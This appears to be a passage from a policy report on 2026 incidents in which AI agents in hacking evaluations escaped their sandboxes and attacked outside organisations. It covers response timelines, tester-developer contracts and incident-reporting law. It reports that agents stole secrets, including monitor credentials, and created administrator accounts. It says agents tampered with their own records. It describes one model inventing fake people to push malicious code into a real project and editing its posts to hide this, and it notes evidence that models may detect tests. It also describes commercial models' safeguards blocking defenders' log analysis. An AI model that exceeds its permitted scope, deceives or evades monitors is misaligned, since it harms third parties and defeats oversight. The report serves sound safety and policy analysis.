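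The attack faded before anyone is known to have intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators. METR thinks some external process probably ended them but doesn't know what. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant this as a response to the attack.

The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of OpenAI's internal decisions still comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which placed its own response process out of scope. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which leave out the sighting in late May and the alert of 19 July. It could redact non-public information, although METR reports that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth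 roughly $400,000. The researchers needed AI to read so much text, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

### How Hugging Face contained an unknown attacker

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion on its own, when the language models it uses to sort through security signals connected several that pointed to a compromise. Its staff closed the path the attacker had used, removed the attacker from the affected machines, rebuilt those machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On 13 July the remaining agents lost their access. METR's transcripts show some of them trying to work out why passwords no longer worked, and one waiting for a service to recover because it had concluded that the service was overloaded.

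Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. It could contain the attack anyway because it owned everything it had to close. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were operating from a Modal customer's application.

Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it didn't yet know that it had to. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own internal systems. Hugging Face and OpenAI each controlled part of the response, but for six days OpenAI didn't know that Hugging Face was looking for whoever could shut the agents down.

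Hugging Face's investigators also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the material consisted of real attack commands. Few response plans would have anticipated this. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days Hugging Face says it would usually take, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed inside the company. In this case, the defenders benefited from the same lack of outside control that makes open-weight models hard to contain.

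Hugging Face's response was imperfect. The attackers moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach from the public disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

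At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service. It was 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. O'Brien and colleagues had set their imaginary emergency at the same hour. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert.

The agents expanded their access during that time. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys to internal systems, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine underneath their sandbox. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account on the package service, and responders did not delete it until 00:55 the next day, about eight hours later. In a separate run that day, another internal model regained administrator access using material that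 agents had left behind earlier in the month.

OpenAI calls the people who acted "incident responders" and doesn't describe them further. They had less information than the table suggests, because the alert didn't identify ExploitGym as the source, and OpenAI made that connection later. OpenAI hasn't published when a person first opened the alert, so outsiders can't tell how the delay was split between waiting for someone to look, investigating, and getting permission.

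If the 30-minute rule had applied, a pause would have been due at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The rule would also have had to specify what to pause when responders didn't know which workload was responsible. The cautious choice is to pause everything connected to the affected service, which would interrupt a lot of unrelated research. OpenAI did roughly this on 20 July, when it cut off all outbound network access from the research environment. To do it at dawn on a Sunday, the person on call needs standing authority to halt other teams' work without first getting an executive's approval.

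The earlier alerts had also come at weekends, on Saturday 27 June and Sunday 5 July. Three cases don't prove that staffing was to blame, and the responders investigated each one. But the timing shows that the first people to face this kind of decision may be an on-call team rather than the senior people a framework is likely to name.

### Ten days to find every copy

On 20 July, responders found credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. When they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials revoked, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI thus discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

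That day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. Its responders also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. These steps ended the test and closed known routes back in, but the model that had caused most of the trouble was still available to other teams for other work.

By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload involving the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference (running a model to get output) for the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, one that had been receiving little traffic.

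These dates don't quite fit together. If every workload in the family was off by 23 July, there should have been little left to stop on 25 July and nothing to find on 29 July. The later steps may have covered derivatives or copies that the first count missed. Either way, the shutdown described in an internal report included only the workloads people knew about. A plan for stopping a model would need a current list of its copies and derivatives, and a check by someone outside the team reporting the shutdown.

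By this stage it was much clearer who was in charge. The response teams reported regularly to executives, and the company briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was accepting slower research in exchange for those controls. No senior person is known to have faced that trade-off on 27 June.

### How much was clear only in hindsight

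OpenAI's explanation is that several unusual things happened together: many of the tasks may have been impossible, the models rarely gave up, agents took on one another's goals through an unintended channel, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, but in its post of the same day it writes "should have", which comes close to admitting fault.

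The people on call have a reasonable defence. Security teams see many alerts, and the important one is easy to pick out after the damage is done. The employee who spoke to Booth said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. If those earlier escapes ended harmlessly, the advice on 27 June fit that experience.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) argues more harshly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. This seems right about late May and 27 June. On both occasions staff saw agents break limits that OpenAI had set, and they could recognise that without foreseeing an attack on another company. OpenAI has a better excuse for the hours after 12:03 on 19 July, when the responders had an ambiguous alert and no known source. A history of harmless escapes can count against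 OpenAI as well as for it, because people who patch one escape after another can get used to them.

On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down a different internal deployment after a model left its sandbox. Its response to such escapes seems to have depended on which team saw the evidence and what the model was being used for.

The harder objection is that a rule that stopped a run at every broken limit could halt a lot of harmless research. OpenAI has not published how often agents broke such limits during May and June. If it happened ten times, a strict rule would have disrupted little research, but if it happened thousands of times, OpenAI would have needed to fix its sandboxes before any rule about stopping could work.

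Stopping the evaluations on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped them for two days eight days later, and the intrusion still followed. An earlier stop would have helped only if it had lasted until someone pieced together what the different teams had seen.

### The pauses that followed

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described great cost and delay to its research. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26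 August.

OpenAI separately delayed Astra, then its next major model. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. It expanded testing and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

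OpenAI imposed all these pauses on itself and decided when to lift them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether two weeks was long enough, or what evidence OpenAI would need to resume the largest run. Still, the company showed it could stop expensive work for weeks, so cost is a weaker explanation for why it let a single evaluation continue in June.

The Astra delay also followed a written rule. The *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards, and the possibility that Astra had crossed the threshold was enough to trigger that requirement. In late May and June, staff had direct evidence that agents were already breaking their limits, but OpenAI has not disclosed any rule that specified what had to happen next.

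## Who stops a test that an outside firm runs

In the Hugging Face breach, one company owned the models, built the test and employed the people who could end it. Developers also give unreleased models to outside testers, which divides control of the test between two firms. The developer controls access to the model and often switches off some of its safeguards for the test. The tester builds the environment and decides what the model can reach from it. If the model then attacks somebody else's computers, the victim can't end the run, just as Hugging Face couldn't.

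Two groups of similar incidents became public within two weeks of OpenAI's first disclosure. Irregular, a company that tests models for several competing developers, ran the tests in one group. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran those in the other.

### A network that should have been closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was in April, and all three involved test environments that Irregular supplied.

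The search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) therefore raised the total to four incidents in seven runs. It had also scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found nothing else as severe.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company's first account explains what each thought the other had arranged. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's post-mortem of 14 August, argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers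 use the internet. If Irregular ran some tests with a connection and others without one, an open connection may not have looked like a fault.

Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. It normally checks for such clashes, but it missed this little-known site. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it. The model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

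In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from the company to get further into its systems. In the third July case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model in the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Giving the model a way to abort might have prevented that attack.

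### Why nobody ended the runs

The misunderstanding explains the open connection, but the lack of effective monitoring was a separate failure that both companies could have corrected. Anthropic lists several checks that could have exposed the problem sooner, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had the least visibility into tests run by third parties.

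The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given a person on call time to respond. Irregular says the incidents were very hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because ordinary security tools flag almost everything a model does in a hacking test. That is a good defence if the monitor has to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one, but it is weaker for a test that should have had no internet access, since any connection to an outside address would have been enough reason to stop.

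Anthropic reports that when it later ran its monitors on the transcripts, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Whoever watches a test therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a record of network traffic.

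Of the models in the three July incidents, only the research model stopped after recognising that its target was real. This may have been luck, since the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. On that revised account, both companies share responsibility for prevention, because Irregular could have closed the network but only Anthropic could change how Claude was trained.

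### One environment, several customers

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the first three incidents by Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also escaped an Irregular test and exploited a real website, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Meta's models had also compromised an outside organisation during testing with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

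Anthropic could stop its own tests, but only Irregular could close the environment to every customer. Irregular heard about the problem four days after Anthropic had stopped. Neither company has said whether another developer's models used the environment during those four days. Anthropic spent part of that time confirming what it had found, but it could have warned Irregular about the open connection before identifying the victims.

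### The UK government's test of Mythos 5

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. In late July it was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for models to attack, with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

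In 10 of the runs, the agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

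AISI had made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also went outside the permitted scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't explicitly told them how they were allowed to use the internet, because it had previously been unclear that models with safety training needed to be told.

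The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's work within minutes and found the malicious code. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. OpenAI's responders, who received a vaguer alert on 19 July, took more than five hours to begin stopping runs.

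AISI's fast response depended partly on luck. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. If it hadn't used Tor, it might have continued for longer, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation itself.

The developers couldn't have worked out what was happening from their own models' behaviour. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Only AISI could see both companies' runs. AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after ending the tests.

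AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on 23 October. AISI's researchers replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often attacked even when it said, on being asked directly, that doing so would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found similar problems in other companies' models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original transcript, the model launched the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

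Both investigations ranked Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. If the models detected the test, the improvement could disappear outside it. Testers have to decide how to contain the next model before this is settled, and AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

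Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). But AISI was running the test without those systems, and Anthropic wasn't monitoring it.

| Test | Who could have stopped it | Who was watching | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Anthropic or Irregular | No effective live monitoring | Nobody intervened |
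| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Anthropic or Irregular | PyPI's automatic security checks, which covered only the package | PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
| Anthropic's research model at Irregular | Anthropic or Irregular | No effective live monitoring | The model stopped by itself |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | OpenAI or Irregular | No effective live monitoring | Irregular paused the evaluations after discovering the incident |
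| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | AISI, or the developers by withdrawing access | AISI's general security monitoring | AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert |

### What a contract would have to assign

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. The prompt should state what the model may touch and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should end the run and alert a human if the model leaves the permitted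 scope.

These practices would probably have prevented most of the damage at Irregular. But Anthropic doesn't specify whether that human works for the developer or the tester, how quickly one must alert the other, or who may restart the test. A contract would have to settle those points, starting with network access. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. The document would be more useful if it named one person at each company who had confirmed whether the internet was reachable, since each company can easily assume the other has checked.

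Either party should be able to stop a run without the other's consent, because a mistaken delay can harm outsiders who never agreed to the test, whereas a mistaken stop wastes only some testing time. That lost time still matters to the tester. The testing firm Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, so a one-day pause uses up between a third and a half of the schedule. Unless the contract extends the deadline after a stop, the tester has a reason to let a run it has doubts about finish.

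The contract also needs a deadline for warning the other party, and permission to warn other customers of the same environment without revealing whose model was involved. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. Its customers compete with one another, so without an agreement, lawyers could spend days negotiating over a transcript that another developer needs in order to check its own runs.

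Restarting should require both parties' agreement, because each knows about different faults. In August each company set its own condition for restarting. Anthropic resumed outside tests once its new practices were in place, while Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new containment process, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. A developer that runs its own tests can act alone. In a 9 October report on unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, Anthropic said it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

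OpenAI promised in August to review its arrangements with outside testers, including stop conditions, monitoring and escalation.

These terms are harder to write for a government tester such as AISI. Its findings are useful partly because the developer doesn't control the test, and a developer that watched every run live would see the tasks and could train its next model on them. As a compromise, AISI could run the developer's monitor on AISI's machines and send the alerts to its own staff. The developer could keep the power to cut off its model if AISI reported an attack on an outsider and couldn't contain it.

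### The risk of discouraging outside tests

Outside testing is a safeguard, and heavy duties on testers could reduce it. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers already often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which makes their results less reliable. A small firm that faced unlimited liability for whatever a model did might refuse the most dangerous tests. The developer would then run those tests itself or skip them.

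Developers can also choose not to submit a model for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The release shows how little AISI could do if a developer found its terms too demanding, though it doesn't show that the July incident was Anthropic's reason.

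Removing the internet from every test could also hide dangerous capabilities, because a model that looks harmless in a sealed network may be much more capable with the tools that a real attacker would download. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as good science in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "You just don't test without monitoring", but was wary of rushing to legislate after each incident.

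The worry about deterring testers applies much more to open-ended liability than to a duty to monitor the test and stop it. Anthropic built and deployed a live monitor for its own evaluations within about a month of finding the incidents. Smaller testers may not be able to do that, but developers could supply the software and pay for the extra hours. A tester that still couldn't monitor a model with its safeguards off and internet access on should test it offline and accept a less realistic result.

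## Which incidents must be reported to authorities, and how fast

The law determines when a company must report an incident to the government, though a contract can settle when a tester and a developer warn each other. In the United States, the relevant laws have so far come from the states, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. California enacted the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of its wording and take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has separate rules under its AI Act.

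Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California concluded that it did not cover the breach.

### Who reports, and to whom

SB 53 places the reporting duty on "frontier developers" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large" frontier developer and has further duties.

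A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report can be short. The state's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

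New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline, but sends reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

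Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

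"Without undue delay" is vague, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines for each type of incident. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

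| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| When the clock starts | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved |
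| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect confidential information |
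| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the fine, and only a large frontier developer has to pay it. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold has the same duty to report, but these laws set no penalty for failing to do so. The New York figures come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois figures from the engrossed version of the Illinois bill.

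The reports are only partly confidential. California's officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Each state will also publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### The plan a large developer must publish

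The same state laws now require most large American developers to publish a safety framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A large developer must review its framework every year, publish any important change within 30 days with a justification, and follow the framework. It can be fined for not following it even if nobody was harmed.

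The statute requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The company doesn't have to name who may shut down a model or who approves a restart, so a description like OpenAI's, with its unnamed response teams, probably satisfies the statute. New York requires a little more, a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" each subject. In the EU, signatories must clearly assign roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, but they publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this helps reduce risk.

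California's weak point is verifying compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to do this and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois has a better approach, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for the framework. To do this properly, the auditor would have to ask who can stop a model, which none of the published frameworks makes clear.

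Large developers must also regularly send the states a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California requires this every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. An agency could learn of a problem with an internal model from these summaries before a reportable incident occurred, though perhaps months after the problem arose.

### Four different starting points

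How strict a reporting deadline is depends partly on when it starts. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", which can mean learning what happened or concluding that it meets the legal definition. On the second reading, the 15 days don't start while a company's lawyers are still debating whether the definition applies. Illinois mostly prevents this delay because its 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York uses the same test and adds a second starting point, when the company determines that such an incident has occurred.

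ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the EU's 15-day reporting tier as running from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI knew by 17 July 2026 that somebody had broken into Hugging Face, but it didn't connect the attack to its own models until 20 July. A deadline counted this way would have run from that later date. This is fair to a company that honestly doesn't know its model was involved, but it also gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report.

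For that breach, the choice of deadline made little practical difference after 20 July, because OpenAI went public on 21 July, before even a 72-hour limit would have expired. When the clock starts matters much more if a law covers earlier warning signs. Suppose a state had required a report whenever an agent broke out of the limits of its test. OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June that this had happened. A 72-hour clock would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and a 15-day clock on 12 July, the second day of the attack. Even if the agency had done nothing with the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done, and might have asked other teams what they had seen.

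The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies a gap in the 24-hour rule. The rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk to life, which under most of the definition means someone has already been hurt. A developer that sees its model about to cause a first injury may therefore have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

### The July breach, tested against the law

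An event is a critical safety incident if it meets any one of four criteria. New York and Illinois use the same four. The criteria can be applied to the OpenAI incident, in which the company's agents escaped their sandboxes, tampered with some records of their own work, and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have been injured.

The first category covers accessing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury. The agents were trying to get credentials, code and information about how their test was scored. Even if they had taken a model's weights, the theft would not have fallen into this category, because no one was injured.

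The second limb is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by scale and by type. The scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The type is one of three things a model might do:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
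- evade the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI's agents did the second and third of these, but the damage was far below the required scale. A lawyer could argue that this part of the law requires a large risk but only some harm. That reading is strained, because a risk of mass casualties has hardly "materialized" when there are no casualties. A fall in a company's share price wouldn't count as property damage either, because the law excludes lost equity value.

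The third limb covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The July incident is hard to describe as anything other than a loss of control, but it caused neither death nor bodily injury, so it does not meet this limb either.

The fourth limb is the only one that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the model does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

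The July incident arguably met the first two parts. The agents falsified parts of their own records during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that wasn't meant to elicit deception. But the tampering METR found was small in scale, and OpenAI saw no effect on the logs its monitors read. It is even harder to judge whether the conduct showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, because the law gives no way to measure it. Hundreds of agents jointly breaking into another company looks like evidence of increased risk, but an official could reasonably answer that stealing four code repositories falls far short of a billion dollars of damage.

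On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. For three of the four limbs, this follows directly from the law's text. In the remark Pho reported, Snow didn't explain which part of the fourth was missing. He spoke before METR published its evidence of tampering in late August, so the state took its position without the best public evidence on the fourth limb, the only one open to argument. The office was still defending its position in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

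Legislators chose to leave this gap. Shortly before the bill passed, its sponsors narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits. The law's whistleblower section still uses broader wording, under which theft of model weights that damages property meets the first part of the incident definition. That wording helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't expand what the company must report.

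New York and Illinois adopted the narrow definition before anyone could test it. New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If the same breach happened in 2027, the shorter deadlines in those states would make no difference, because the breach would still not meet the definition's criteria.

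The EU's rules fit the facts better. The Code's five-day tier is meant for serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, and counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could rely on that exemption for the research model behind most of the attack, which it never meant to release. The exemption fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well because it is a commercial model. OpenAI and Anthropic both notified the European Commission of their incidents, although a company can do so without accepting that it had to.

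### Models below the compute threshold

An event that fits one of the four categories is reportable only if the model involved was trained with enough computing power. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this matches a threshold in a federal executive order on AI.

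Compute has become a poor guide to which models are most capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If one of those models caused a death, the state laws would not require its developer to report it, since they at most encourage reports about smaller models.

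Outsiders also can't tell which models the laws cover. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, though Anthropic had published a compliance framework for SB 53 the month before. Companies may keep complying when they aren't sure the law covers them, but an agency can't easily make them.

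The threshold does have practical advantages. A developer can estimate its computing budget before training starts but learns a model's capabilities only afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The EU also uses a compute threshold, but it sets its presumption at 10^25, ten times lower, and lets the Commission designate models below that on other grounds. This covers many more models while keeping the simplicity of a numerical test.

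California can revisit the figure through a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't include the definition of "critical safety incident", so the review could bring more models under the law without covering another incident like the one in July.

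### Proposals to change SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect them with stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI would define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

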